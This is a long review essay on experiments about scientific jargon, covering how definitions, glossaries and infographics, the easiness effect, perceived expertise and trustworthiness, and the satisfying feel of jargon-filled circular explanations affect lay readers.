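An earlier trial suggests that it matters whether readers have to look up definitions themselves. Lalor, Woolf and Yu (2019), in *Improving Electronic Health Record Note Comprehension With NoteAid*, gave 97 online workers a longer version of the test. Workers with no help scored 83%. Those given a link to MedlinePlus, the US National Library of Medicine's reference site, could search it for anything they didn't know, and they scored 85%. Those whose questions came with NoteAid's definitions attached scored 92%, significantly better than workers with no help.

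The researchers point out that people who must search themselves may not realise which term matters, or may wrongly assume they know it. This is plausible, but each group had only 27 to 41 people. The researchers also did not monitor whether anyone used the MedlinePlus link or directly test the difference between the two kinds of help.

### Putting a picture beside the jargon

Riggs, Shulman and Lopez (2022), in *Using infographics to reduce the negative effects of jargon*, tested whether infographics could help readers while leaving the jargon in place. They gave 643 US adults an explanation of how mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 work. They made four versions, which used either jargon or simpler synonyms and appeared either as plain paragraphs or as an infographic. According to Golden's summary of the study on the site SciComm Bites, *Scientific jargon*, the researchers took both the jargon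 and the infographic from a *Washington Post* article of April 2021.

In the paragraph version, jargon was associated with lower fluency, more resistance to the message, lower credibility and a weaker intention to get vaccinated. None of these associations was detectable in the infographic version. The infographic improved responses only when the message contained jargon.

Each version had about 160 people, so a link could lose statistical significance without disappearing. The effect on vaccination was also indirect, so it has the same weakness as the Ohio State results. Besides adding pictures, the infographic separated the sentences and placed each next to a matching image, and this layout alone may have made the text easier to read.

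The mRNA experiment measured fluency, resistance, credibility and intention, but not whether readers learned how the vaccine works. A better reading experience also does not reliably change what people plan to do. *Infographics on risks associated with COVID-19* (Felgendreff, Siegers and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in Germany, with 824 and 1,056 people, on the AstraZeneca vaccine after reports of blood clots. Infographics comparing the vaccine's benefits and risks made vaccination seem less risky but did not change people's intention to get vaccinated. These infographics presented risk information rather than explaining how a vaccine works, so they are only loosely comparable to the mRNA study.

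### Why pop-ups failed in Ohio and worked in Massachusetts

The experiments defined different things, in different places, for readers with different reasons to look at the definitions, so their differing findings don't contradict each other.

| Experiment | What the researchers explained | Where the explanation stood | Did readers have to seek it out? | How the text felt | Test answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
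| Bullock and colleagues | Technical terms, ten per paragraph | Pop-up | Yes, with no test to prepare for | No detectable change | Not tested |
| Kerwer and colleagues, glossary | Psychological concepts | List after the text | Partly: it was on the page | Better | No gain |
| Kerwer and colleagues, replacement | Psychological concepts | In the sentence | No | Better | About 5 points higher |
| Grossman Liu and colleagues | Medical abbreviations | In the sentence | No | Not reported | 33 points higher |
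| Lalor and colleagues, hospital trial | Medical terms | Pop-up | Yes, while answering questions | Not reported | 8 points higher |
| Riggs and colleagues | The vaccine's mechanism, in pictures | Beside each sentence | No | Jargon's disadvantage no longer detectable | Not tested |

The two pop-up experiments most likely had different results because the hospital participants had a use for the definitions and the Ohio State participants did not. The hospital participants saw each question on the screen along with the pop-ups, and a definition could lead straight to the answer. In one passage, the definition of "ferritin" helped readers see that the highlighted words described a blood test for iron.

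The hospital trial was therefore an open-book test, and its result does not show that people remembered anything. Kerwer and colleagues gave their readers a harder task by putting the questions on a separate page after the summary. This difference could explain why definitions raised scores in Lowell but the German glossary did not.

The researchers also used different measures of how the text felt to readers. The Ohio State ratings depended partly on whether the terms felt familiar, and a definition does not make a strange word familiar. Kerwer and colleagues asked whether the language was easy to read and the information understandable, and readers could reasonably have considered the glossary when answering. A glossary could therefore improve Kerwer and colleagues' ratings even if the words remained unfamiliar.

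Even so, the German ratings count against Shulman's broader claim that telling people what terms mean "doesn't matter". If jargon put readers off by making them feel that a text was not for them, even when the terms were explained, a glossary should not have raised their ratings as much as removing the terms did. Readers given a glossary felt more able to join a discussion, whereas readers given jargon in the Ohio State study reportedly felt less qualified to do so.

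Nobody has yet compared a pop-up, a glossary, an in-sentence definition and a picture on the same text, using both ratings and comprehension questions. The explanations above fit the results, but how much each contributes is unclear.

### What to expect when a term has to stay

When a writer can't drop a term, because readers will meet it elsewhere or no plain phrase is exact, the safest choice is probably to explain it in the same sentence, so readers don't have to look elsewhere for the meaning. The evidence for this is indirect, because Kerwer and colleagues' replacement version used only the plain description and never the term. A writer could get close to that version by naming the term once beside its description and using the description from then on. This would probably help a few more readers in a hundred grasp the main point and make the text feel noticeably easier.

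Writing out an abbreviation can greatly improve understanding, and may be all that is needed if readers know the full words. "Myocardial infarction (heart attack)" should be much easier to understand than either "MI" or "myocardial infarction".

A glossary at the end should make readers more comfortable and confident, but it probably won't help them take in the main message. The added confidence could be a drawback if readers then overestimate what they know. Kerwer and colleagues think a glossary may still be worthwhile for teaching the vocabulary itself, though they note that this needs testing.

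Pictures can make unavoidable jargon less off-putting, and perhaps keep it from reducing the message's credibility. They suit things with parts and steps, such as a vaccine entering a cell, better than abstract concepts. There is no evidence here that pictures improve understanding.

Pop-up definitions suit people who want an answer, such as patients reading their own test results. Casual readers will mostly ignore them, and following a link to a reference site takes even more effort. Underlining does help with everyday words that have a special meaning, such as "attention", because it alerts readers that the word is a technical term.

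## Does jargon make a writer seem more expert or less trustworthy?

Jargon can make a writer seem both more expert and less trustworthy. In one German experiment, readers judged experts who used a lot of medical jargon to be more competent than experts who used everyday words, but also less honest and less well-meaning. A later experiment with twelve times as many people also found a loss of perceived honesty and good will, but no gain in perceived expertise. There is therefore better evidence that lay readers hold jargon against a writer's character than that they distrust plain writing.

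Some psychologists worry that plain language makes readers too sure of their own judgement, a problem they call the easiness effect. The evidence for this is mixed too.

### Two predictions about the writer

Lay readers usually can't check an expert's claims, so they look for signs that the expert knows the subject. Vocabulary is a reasonable sign, since most people pick up technical terms through training. Tania Lombrozo, whose experiments with Cruz also found that jargon raised perceived expertise, thinks jargon alone is no reason to mistrust a text. Horizons' *Specialist jargon hides trivialities* (2025) quotes Lombrozo as writing, "In many cases, jargon can be a good cue to expertise."

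Communication accommodation theory predicts the opposite. According to the theory, people make their language more like a listener's to show that they belong together, and keep it different to mark distance. If a doctor writes "antihypertensive" instead of "blood-pressure-lowering", the patient may conclude that the doctor doesn't much care whether patients understand.

Trust has several parts, so jargon could make a writer seem both more expert and less trustworthy. In *Communicating Psychological Research Findings to the Public*, the plan for an experiment on summaries for lay readers, psychologists expected that technical terms might make authors look more expert but less warm.

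### More competent, less well-meaning

Zimmermann and Jucks tested both predictions on 98 people, nearly all current or former university students and about half psychology majors. Each participant read ten posts by experts about nutrition myths, on subjects such as coffee and dementia or how many eggs are healthy. Five posts used Greek and Latin medical terms and five used everyday German words.

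German suits this kind of test because almost all everyday medical terms have a Greek or Latin synonym. The jargon posts contained the same information as the plain ones, whereas the Ohio State researchers had replaced short explanations with jargon. Each jargon post also had one complicated sentence that the plain version split in two, so grammar may account for a little of the effect.

Participants rated the experts on a slightly longer version of the questionnaire by Hendriks and colleagues, on which 1 meant "competent" and 7 meant "incompetent". The table reverses those scores, so higher numbers mean more trust.

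| Rating | Heavy jargon | Everyday words | Effect of jargon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise (1–7) | 5.18 | 4.81 | +0.37 |
| Integrity (1–7) | 4.42 | 4.58 | −0.16 |
| Benevolence (1–7) | 4.34 | 4.53 | −0.19 |
| All trust items together (1–7) | 4.70 | 4.66 | +0.04 |
| Credibility of the information (1–5) | 2.97 | 2.99 | −0.02 |

Jargon raised the expert's perceived expertise by a little under half a standard deviation and lowered perceived integrity and benevolence by around 0.3 standard deviations each. All three effects were very unlikely to be due to chance. They cancelled out when averaged, so jargon made no detectable difference to overall trust in the expert. It also made no detectable difference to how credible readers found the information.

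Zimmermann and Jucks mainly wanted to test their hypothesis that language is more credible when it fits the audience. They told about half the participants that the posts came from a forum where medical professionals talk among themselves, and the rest that the experts were advising laypeople. Jargon raised credibility by 0.08 points in the professional forum and lowered it by 0.10 points in the advisory one. They took this as support for their hypothesis.

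That support is weak. The effects are about 0.1 points on a five-point scale, and the result reached significance (p = .04) only because Zimmermann and Jucks used one-sided tests throughout. A two-sided test would give about .08. Jargon also seemed to lower benevolence ratings more when experts used it with laypeople (0.27 points) than with colleagues (0.10), as accommodation theory predicts, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

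Readers rated the language as less suited to people who knew little when it contained jargon (2.51, against 3.46 without it). This was the largest effect in the experiment, and it was about as large in the professional forum, where the experts were supposedly addressing other doctors. Zimmermann and Jucks suspect that participants were judging how well the language suited anyone who might be reading, including themselves. If so, experts who write for each other in public shouldn't count on outsiders to make allowances for the intended audience. Still, readers rated experts in the professional forum 0.27 points higher for benevolence overall, perhaps because a doctor talking to colleagues seems to have less to gain from a lay reader's approval.

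In an earlier study by the same research group, *Believing in Expertise* (Thon and Jucks, 2017), 127 people read online health information from authors with medical or nonmedical credentials, written in technical or everyday language. Each participant saw all four combinations. Medical credentials made authors seem more expert. Everyday language made authors seem more trustworthy and their information more credible, so jargon reduced credibility, which it did not do in the nutrition experiment.

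According to Thon and Jucks, readers knew that they favoured writers with credentials but apparently did not realise that they also judged writers more harshly for using technical language. Asking people whether jargon bothers them may therefore be a poor way to find out.

### The easiness effect

Long before the Ohio State experiment, Lisa Scharrer and Rainer Bromme, psychologists at the University of Münster, and their colleagues worried instead that plain language might be too persuasive.

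*The seduction of easiness* (Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues, 2012) reports two experiments in which lay readers read short arguments for scientific claims, such as causal claims in medicine. The difficult versions contained many technical terms, which the easy versions translated into familiar words. The claims were fictitious, so that readers would have few prior opinions about them. Readers found the easy arguments more persuasive, were more confident in their own evaluation of them, and were less inclined to ask an expert for help in deciding.

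This combination is called the easiness effect. Scharrer and colleagues regard it as a problem because understanding an explanation is different from knowing whether it is true. Someone can understand how chillies might lower blood pressure without knowing whether the studies were well run or whether others contradict them. Only people with training can judge that, and a difficult text at least reminds lay readers that they lack it.

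Scharrer and three colleagues then used real articles in *When science becomes too easy* (2017). According to Fradera (2017), in *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers*, 73 Germans with a range of educational backgrounds imagined that a friend with a health problem had asked them whether a medical claim was true. They read one article about each of four claims, reproduced word for word with its origin hidden. Two articles came from digests for medical professionals and two from the popular press, such as the tabloid *Bild*.

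Readers found both kinds of article credible, and both increased their belief in the claims. But they agreed more with the claims in the press articles, felt surer of their own judgement after reading them, and felt less need to consult an expert. Scharrer and colleagues wrote that simplified articles may give readers the impression that they already have "a fairly complete picture of the issue at hand" (quoted in Times Higher Education, *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*).

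Using real articles makes the finding more relevant to everyday life but harder to interpret, because tabloid stories and medical digests differ in much more than vocabulary. The digests kept more technical detail, and the press stories probably had fewer caveats and a more confident tone. Any of these differences could explain why readers agreed more with the press stories.

A later experiment by Scharrer's group, reported in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (2021), gives a better idea of the size of the effect. It used easy and difficult texts that differed only in technical terms and abbreviations. The researchers recruited 43 students who strongly believed that people are causing climate change. Each student read four texts of about 240 words, an easy and a difficult one that agreed with this belief and an easy and a difficult one that blamed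 natural causes.

| Rating after reading (1–7) | Easy text | Difficult text |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the claim | 4.40 | 3.87 |
| Credibility of the author | 4.33 | 3.49 |
| Confidence in own judgement | 3.95 | 3.28 |
| Wish to rely on an expert | 4.28 | 4.63 |

The largest difference is in the credibility of the author, and it favours plain language. Competence is only one part of credibility, so readers may still have thought the author of the difficult text more learned. But they did not find that author more believable. (Two sentences in the paper's results section have the finding on experts the wrong way round, but the averages and the discussion agree that easy texts reduced the wish for an expert.)

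These effects appeared only when the text agreed with what the students already believed. When a text blamed the sun or the earth's orbit for climate change, clear writing did not make the students agree more or find its author more credible. The sample was small and included nobody who doubted human-caused climate change, so it's unclear whether sceptics would respond the same way. If the pattern is general, plain wording mainly helps claims that readers are already inclined to accept.

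Scharrer's group describes the easiness effect in its studies as medium to large, meaning roughly half a standard deviation or more. It isn't clear that this amounts to overconfidence. Even after the easy texts, the students' confidence in their own judgement averaged 3.95, just below the midpoint of the scale. After the press articles in the 2017 study, readers still said they weren't fully confident. Easy texts seem to make people who doubt their own judgement doubt it somewhat less. That might be a mistake or a fair response to having understood something, and a fictitious claim has no correct answer to check their judgement against.

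The worry is more serious when a simple text is false. Scharrer's group reported in *Judging scientific information* (2019) that the effect persists even when readers can judge the source instead, and even when the source is obviously not credible. In other experiments, the group warned readers that a topic was complex or controversial, or that fact-checkers disputed the text. The warnings made readers more cautious but did not remove the advantage of easy texts.

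For *A new dimension of simplified science communication* (2025), psychologists at the University of Cologne showed 179 students who were not studying psychology animated summaries of four psychology studies. One group heard the scientific abstracts and the other heard plain-language versions. Students who heard the plain versions found the research more credible (5.16 against 4.56 out of 7) and felt more able to evaluate it (3.52 against 3.11). They were not detectably more willing to make a decision without further information, and both groups averaged around 3 on that question. Some of the students had first watched a four-and-a-half-minute video about the easiness effect and how to resist it, but it made no difference.

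### A larger experiment found neither drawback

By the early 2020s, researchers had suggested that plain language might make readers overrate their own judgement and make the writer look less expert. Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025), in *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, looked for a level of jargon low enough to keep a text understandable but high enough to avoid both problems.

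In one experiment, 1,192 people read an online text with more or less jargon, depending on their group. They then reported how far they agreed with the text, how certain they were, and whether they wanted to consult an expert. They also rated the author's expertise, integrity and benevolence. The experiment was a conceptual replication, which means it tested earlier ideas with new materials instead of repeating an earlier procedure exactly.

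Avoiding jargon made the author seem more honest and well-meaning, without making them seem less expert or producing the easiness effect. Fick and colleagues conclude that there may be little need for a middle ground, because leaving out jargon sensibly "can even enhance trust in scientific experts".

Jargon was again linked to credibility ratings through ease of reading, as feelings-as-information theory would predict, but not through readers' judgements of their own understanding. Yet Fick and colleagues also report that jargon did not lower the source's credibility or perceived expertise overall. Some benefit of jargon may have offset the extra effort of reading it, as in the invented dam notice. Or the effect through ease of reading may have been too small to show up in a direct comparison, since a study can detect an indirect effect more easily than a total effect of the same size.

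### Why the results differ

Chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement about expertise. The effect in the nutrition experiment was too strong to be chance, at least for those readers and posts. Fick and colleagues had enough readers that they should have detected an effect of similar size, even if they divided those readers among several versions.

The difference in design between the two experiments probably matters more. Zimmermann and Jucks's participants read five posts with jargon and five without, so they could compare the writers, and an expert who writes "antihypertensive" seems more knowledgeable beside one who doesn't. Fick and colleagues' participants read only one text, so they had nothing to compare it with. If this explanation is right, jargon makes a writer seem more expert mostly when readers also see plainer writers, which could well happen in a comment thread or a televised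 debate but less often with a single article.

Comparison doesn't explain the easiness effect as well, because each student in the Cologne experiment saw only one kind of summary and the plain summaries still seemed more credible. But the plain summaries were separate texts written for the public, with different pictures and explanations and no statistics. The Cologne researchers also suspect that the cartoon style made the research look less complex. Replacing terms in an otherwise identical text is a much smaller change.

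Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues (2023), in *Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries*, gave 1,467 lay readers research summaries that varied independently in how easy they were to read and how scientific their style was. In earlier studies of this kind, a scientific style meant features such as references and details of method. Readers found both the author and the text more trustworthy when the style was more scientific. How easy the summaries were to read made no difference to either judgment, and it didn't change the effect of the scientific style.

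Jonas and colleagues had announced their analysis in advance, which makes the result harder to dismiss. It suggests that popular articles may lose authority more because they leave out references and methods than because they leave out jargon. A writer can include references and methods and still use ordinary words. Other experiments have produced conflicting results on how easiness and scientific style compare. In a follow-up, Jonas and Rosman found that easiness could make up for a less scientific style when the content was not very complex.

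Some of the disagreement arises because researchers have used "easiness effect" for several outcomes that don't always occur together: greater agreement, greater credibility, greater confidence and less interest in consulting experts. The Cologne researchers count Bullock and colleagues' Ohio State experiment as a demonstration of the effect, although it didn't ask participants about consulting an expert. In another study by Kerwer's team, people who read plain summaries were keener to see the full article than people who read scientific abstracts, which is roughly the opposite of what the easiness effect should produce. The claim that simple writing persuades people therefore has broader support than the claim that it makes them less likely to seek more information.

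The most consistent result is that jargon lowers perceived integrity and benevolence. It did so in the nutrition experiment and in Fick and colleagues' much larger one, and Thon and Jucks found an effect on trustworthiness in the same direction. The effect probably isn't universal, since Dayton and Dragojevic found that jargon did not detectably reduce their American-accented speaker's credibility. It is also small where figures are available. The drop of 0.19 points in benevolence is equivalent to about one reader in five lowering their rating by one step on a seven-point scale.

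### What a review of 171 publications can tell us

*How to Communicate Science to the Public?* (König, Altenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments on written science communication and lists "avoid jargon" first among its recommendations. The review supports this advice, but for a narrower set of benefits than people might assume.

They searched three databases in December 2022 and included 171 publications, containing 246 relevant studies with between 26 and 10,239 participants each. Only some of these studies concerned jargon. The search was too early to include Jonas and colleagues or the experiment by Fick and colleagues, although Julian Fick co-authored the review.

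| König and colleagues' verdict on avoiding jargon | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| Evidence of an effect | Perceived understanding, perceived ability to use the information, attitudes, perceived risk, intentions, support for public action |
| Evidence of no effect | Trust in science |
| Mixed evidence | Factual knowledge, perceived quality of the research, engagement with science |

König and colleagues reached these verdicts by checking whether each study found a statistically significant main effect, meaning a difference between the versions averaged over all readers. They recommended a strategy if at least two independent studies agreed on at least one outcome and few or none contradicted them. They did not combine effect sizes, as a meta-analysis would.

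Counting results this way can miss small effects. Suppose plain language improves factual knowledge slightly, and ten teams test it with samples that give each a 30% chance of detecting the improvement. About three will report an effect and seven won't, and a reviewer who counts results will call the evidence mixed. König and colleagues acknowledge that many of the studies they reviewed were probably too small to detect typical effects. Their mixed verdict on knowledge is therefore compatible with the gain of a few percentage points that Kerwer and colleagues and the Google team found. Similarly, "no effect" on trust in science may only mean that the studies were too small to detect one.

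Trust in science includes trust in the institution, which a few paragraphs are unlikely to change. Fick and colleagues asked about the honesty and good will of one author, so their result doesn't conflict with the review's.

The count also leaves out studies that reported only interactions, where an effect depends on the reader or the setting. This omission matters for jargon because its effects seem to depend on the speaker, the audience, and what the audience already believes.

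Some of the benefits in the top row have very little evidence behind them. Three papers support better perceived understanding, which is enough to justify the recommendation. But for attitudes, perceived risk and intentions, König and colleagues cite a single paper by Bullock and Shulman on health messages about tanning. For public support they cite only the Ohio State experiment, which reported an indirect effect on support for new technologies and no direct comparison between the groups. By the reviewers' standard of counting main effects, public support should probably not be in that row.

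König and colleagues also rated the risk of bias in the 190 studies that assigned different people to different versions, and gave 89.5% of them a rating of "some concerns", which falls between low and high risk. The usual reason, in 83.2% of these studies, was that the researchers had not published an analysis plan beforehand. Without one, a team that measures agreement, confidence, credibility and interest in experts can emphasise whichever happened to differ between versions. About half the studies also raised concerns about missing data. A middle rating doesn't show that a result is wrong, but since nearly all the studies received it, some of the published effects are probably too large.

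Most of the other studies showed each participant several versions. In 98.2% of these, the reviewers saw a risk that reading one version would influence how people rated the next. Zimmermann and Jucks used this design, so this could account for part of the effect they found on perceived expertise.

*Plain language summaries*, a narrower review of 33 articles that tested summaries written for lay readers, reached a more cautious conclusion. The reviewers found no evidence for most of the rules in the published writing guidelines, and the studies differed too much in design to establish what makes a good summary.

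In their summary table, König and colleagues caution that simple language might reduce a scientist's perceived expertise, which fits Zimmermann and Jucks's findings, and that jargon might increase perceived benevolence and integrity. Zimmermann and Jucks found the reverse of the second claim, and so did Fick and colleagues. The review's main text cites no study for that claim, and the table may have it backwards. Low scores on Zimmermann and Jucks's scale meant high trust, so their averages are easy to misread.

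For writers who fear that plain words will make them look like amateurs, citing relevant research and expert sources is a better option than jargon. König and colleagues recommend it, and several studies linked it to greater trust in science. Citations can make a text harder to follow, though probably less so than a paragraph full of unfamiliar terms.

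## Why can jargon make a poor explanation more satisfying?

Readers often assume that a technical term they don't know supplies whatever an explanation is missing. Cruz and Lombrozo reached this conclusion from nine experiments with 6,698 people, and published their plans for all nine before collecting the data. An unfamiliar word can seem to fill a gap in a thin explanation, but it mostly makes a full one harder to follow. This explains much of the conflict between studies in which jargon impresses readers and studies in which it puts them off.

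### Light from crushed candy

Some hard candies give off a spark of light when someone crushes them. Cruz and Lombrozo wrote explanations of this and of two other little-known phenomena: the crystals that form in wine, and a reported link between scented candles and bladder cancer. Some of the explanations were circular, meaning that they only restated what they were supposed to explain. The circular explanations of the candy were:

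- Plain: "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light."
- Replaced jargon: "Because charged leptons collide, visible electromagnetic waves can be released."
- Added jargon: the plain sentence, with the extra information that "charged leptons collide" and that the light takes "the form of electromagnetic waves".

A complete explanation gives the steps that lead to an effect. For example, crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, the static discharges, and the energy is absorbed and released again as visible light. Complete explanations with added jargon keep the same steps and attach technical terms to them. In the candle example, "dangerous chemicals" becomes "aromatic hydrocarbons, a class of dangerous chemicals".

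Cruz and Lombrozo also wrote minimal explanations, which imply steps without describing them. The minimal explanation for the candles is that burning them causes "a series of physical, chemical and biological changes" that end in uncontrolled cell growth.

A separate group of over 700 people rated the explanations at each level of completeness. Each person read explanations of all three phenomena, with one explanation in plain words, one with added jargon and one with replaced jargon. They rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how satisfying and how comprehensible it was. The comprehensibility ratings measure perceived understanding, since nobody tested what the readers had understood.

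| Explanation | Rating (1–7) | Plain version | Effect of adding jargon | Effect of replacing plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular (Study 1A) | Satisfaction | 2.81 | +0.68 | +0.40 |
| | Comprehensibility | 4.25 | −0.10 | −0.48 |
| Minimal (Study 1B) | Satisfaction | 3.91 | −0.02 | −0.31 |
| | Comprehensibility | 4.82 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete (Study 1C) | Satisfaction | 4.40 | −0.08 | −0.39 |
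| | Comprehensibility | 5.23 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

The effects of −0.02, −0.08 and −0.10 could easily be due to chance, but the others are very unlikely to be. Jargon therefore made explanations more satisfying only when they were circular, even though readers found the circular explanations harder to understand with jargon than with plain words.

Cruz and Lombrozo found that adding jargon to a circular explanation had no detectable effect on how comprehensible it seemed, even though they conclude that jargon always makes an explanation seem less comprehensible. Perhaps readers could still follow the plain sentence and found little else to understand.

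These results help reconcile the two bodies of research. The Ohio State team replaced plain explanations with jargon and asked how easy the text was to read, and Cruz and Lombrozo also found that jargon was harmful under those conditions. Researchers who found benefits had mostly added jargon to poor explanations and asked how satisfying they were.

Hillary Shulman, of the Ohio State team, co-wrote a commentary on the study, *Scientific jargon can be 'satisfying' — but misleading* (Rogers and Shulman, 2025). It describes a dilemma for scientists, who must choose between technical language that reflects precision and authority and simpler language that is as clear as possible. The table suggests that the dilemma is milder, at least for satisfaction. Adding jargon doesn't make an explanation more satisfying when it already explains the steps, so writers who explain them give up little by leaving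 jargon out.

Adding jargon also seems to have raised satisfaction by less than half as much as explaining the steps did. Circular explanations with added jargon averaged about 3.5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.4 for complete explanations in plain words. Even vague, minimal explanations scored higher, at 3.9. These comparisons are rough because different people rated each level of explanation and the fuller explanations were longer.

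### How an unknown word fills a gap

Cruz and Lombrozo propose that lay readers notice the gap in a circular explanation, and that when an unfamiliar term appears roughly where the missing step should be, they take it to be that step. Someone who reads that scented candles cause "base excision repair changes in bladder cells" learns very little about how a candle could cause cancer, but can easily suppose that base excision repair, whatever it is, connects the candle to the tumour.

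In one experiment, 1,014 people each read either two circular explanations or two complete ones. In each pair, one explanation had added jargon. People rated how many gaps each explanation had, from 1 (none) to 7 (many or large ones). Jargon raised satisfaction with the circular explanations by 0.80 points and left satisfaction with the complete ones about the same. It also made the circular explanations seem to have fewer gaps, and did the same to a lesser extent for the complete ones.

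In a mediation analysis, the drop in perceived gaps accounted for 0.48 points of the extra satisfaction, and other routes accounted for 0.37 points. Cruz and Lombrozo also report the total effect, so readers clearly preferred the jargon versions. However, the link between perceived gaps and satisfaction is only a correlation. Participants also rated gaps just before satisfaction, which may have prompted them to base one rating on the other.

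The minimal explanations are a problem for the theory that jargon fills gaps. They left out most of the mechanism, yet adding jargon did not make them more satisfying. Cruz and Lombrozo did not ask participants about gaps in that study, but a phrase like "a series of physical, chemical and biological changes" may have already filled the gap in plain words.

Jargon might instead make explanations more satisfying by making the writer seem like an expert. Participants judged the writers of the jargon versions to be more expert, as readers did in Zimmermann and Jucks's nutrition experiment. But jargon also raised perceived expertise for complete explanations, without making them more satisfying. Cruz and Lombrozo infer that perceived expertise cannot explain the whole pattern. It could still explain part of it, because jargon raised perceived expertise more for circular explanations than for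 complete ones.

Some readers may also have learned something from the terms. Electrons are charged leptons, so anyone who remembers enough physics can correctly infer from the jargon version that the spark involves electricity. To rule this out, Cruz and Lombrozo gave 509 people circular explanations with invented words, made by scrambling the letters of real ones. In the explanation of why food waste produces greenhouse gases, "hydrolysis and acidogenesis" became "dryholysis and egenacidosis".

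Readers still found the explanations with made-up jargon more satisfying and thought they had fewer gaps. Satisfaction rose by about 0.42 points, roughly half the gain from real terms. Readers' sense that there were fewer gaps accounted for about 0.32 points of the rise, and the remaining 0.10 could be chance. The two experiments had different participants, so this comparison is also loose, but it suggests that real terms do more than make an explanation seem to have fewer gaps. "Hydrolysis" may have told some readers a little about the chemistry, or just sounded more plausible than "dryholysis".

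In another experiment, Cruz and Lombrozo put the explanations into mock social media posts. Half of the 1,012 participants rated a post with invented jargon, and the rest rated one without it. One post, which Horizons reproduces, said the candy gives off light "when candy plotens are crushed", where "ploten" is a made-up word. Jargon lowered perceived gaps by 0.44 points, and each one-point drop in perceived gaps was associated with a 0.65-point rise in satisfaction. This accounts for the whole gain in satisfaction of about 0.29 points.

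Everyone in that experiment first looked at two other posts, one with jargon and one without, as a baseline. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people would react to a post with nothing to compare it to.

### A name for a tendency

An earlier experiment co-authored by Lombrozo avoids that problem because each participant read only one text. It starts from a joke by the French playwright Molière, in which a would-be doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it contains a "dormitive virtue", which means only the power to put people to sleep.

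Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017), in *The explanatory effect of a label*, tested whether naming a tendency makes it a more satisfying explanation of someone's behaviour. They gave 160 Americans one of several stories about odd behaviour. In one, a man called Randy takes an expensive painting from his office after a colleague jokingly tells him to. Half the participants read that Randy had a tendency to imitate others and obey commands. The other half read that he had "Depathapy", followed by the same description. The invented name raised satisfaction with the explanation from 3.40 to 4.40 out of 7.

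People who saw the name also thought it more likely that someone else with the same tendency would behave the same way (5.31, against 4.29) and that the cause was biological. They blamed Randy less, though that difference did not reappear in a second experiment. They were not detectably more likely to think that experts recognised the disorder, so the name probably didn't work by suggesting medical authority.

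In a third experiment, the text stated that Randy's condition caused the behaviour, and the name's advantage shrank to about a third of a point. Giffin and colleagues conclude that a name satisfies people because it leads them to infer a hidden cause, and that it adds less when the text already mentions a cause. This is close to the idea that readers use jargon to fill gaps, although their stories were about behaviour and most of Cruz and Lombrozo's topics were in natural science.

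### The appeal of irrelevant neuroscience

The best-known research of this kind concerns brain science. In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of findings in psychology, with or without irrelevant neuroscience. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", which is that people who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only restates the finding. Some versions added that brain scans traced the curse to "frontal lobe brain circuitry".

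Irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more appealing to 81 novices and to 22 students taking a neuroscience course, but not to 48 experts, who found good explanations less satisfying when they included it. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* points out that this material was irrelevant mainly because it restated what readers already knew in the language of neuroscience.

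Added material also makes a text longer, and people tend to like longer explanations. *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* describes a study with 322 people in which length and irrelevant neuroscience each made explanations more satisfying. Length doesn't fully explain Cruz and Lombrozo's results either. Their circular explanations in which jargon replaced plain words were about as long as the plain versions but still 0.40 points more satisfying. The extra length of the versions with added jargon could account for some of the remaining 0.28 points.

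A recent replication supports only part of the original finding. In *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) asked 430 people with varying expertise to rate explanations of 18 phenomena in psychology. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise, as the earlier study would suggest. But it did not clearly help bad explanations more than good ones, the pattern Cruz and Lombrozo's theory depends on. The study may have missed a real difference, because detecting one takes a large sample and Väth and colleagues had planned for 1,000 participants.

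They also report how 887 students at the University of Göttingen rated the "curse of knowledge" explanations, on a scale from −2 to 2, over many years of lectures. Adding neuroscience lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely changed the bad one's, from −0.04 to 0.07. In the online study, ratings differed between phenomena about as much as they differed between good and bad explanations. An average effect across many topics therefore poorly predicts how people will respond to one sentence.

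A meta-analysis of 60 experiments, which Väth and colleagues cite, found that adding neuroscience to explanations had a mild but highly reliable effect on people's judgments. The effect was stronger when the same people could compare versions with and without neuroscience. It was also stronger on satisfaction and self-reported understanding than on how convincing people found an explanation or on mock jurors' verdicts.

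*What Gives a Diagnostic Label Value?* found that both laypeople and mental health professionals saw established diagnostic labels as better explanations, even when the explanations were circular. Professionals may be especially inclined to assume that a label from their own field reflects real knowledge, because it often does.

### What happens when readers try to explain it themselves

Cruz and Lombrozo found two ways to reduce the effect of jargon on circular explanations. One was to ask a follow-up question that only the complete explanation could answer. After reading about the candles, for example, participants had to say how dangerous chemicals change the way cells replicate. People who had read jargon got a question that already contained the jargon, so they couldn't just repeat it as their answer. Everyone had to spend at least 30 seconds on the question before rating the explanation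 again.

Before the question, readers rated circular explanations about 0.95 points more satisfying with jargon than without it. Afterwards, the difference was about 0.55 points. Readers lowered their ratings of the jargon versions by only about 0.2 points and raised their ratings of the plain ones by nearly as much. For complete explanations, the question did not detectably change the effect of jargon on satisfaction.

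Asking readers to write their own explanations worked somewhat better. The 512 participants read four circular explanations, two with jargon, and then explained each phenomenon in their own words. The advantage of jargon fell from about 1.1 points to about 0.5. Participants also became less confident that other people would think well of their explanations of the topics they had read about in jargon, and slightly more confident about their other explanations. Both methods cut the effect of jargon roughly in half, but neither removed it.

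Cruz and Lombrozo then checked whether readers used the jargon in their own explanations. They looked at the 374 participants who had made a serious attempt, leaving out those who had copied an answer from the internet or refused to give one. Only 22.3% of the explanations these participants wrote after reading jargon contained any, though they usually wrote them within minutes of reading it.

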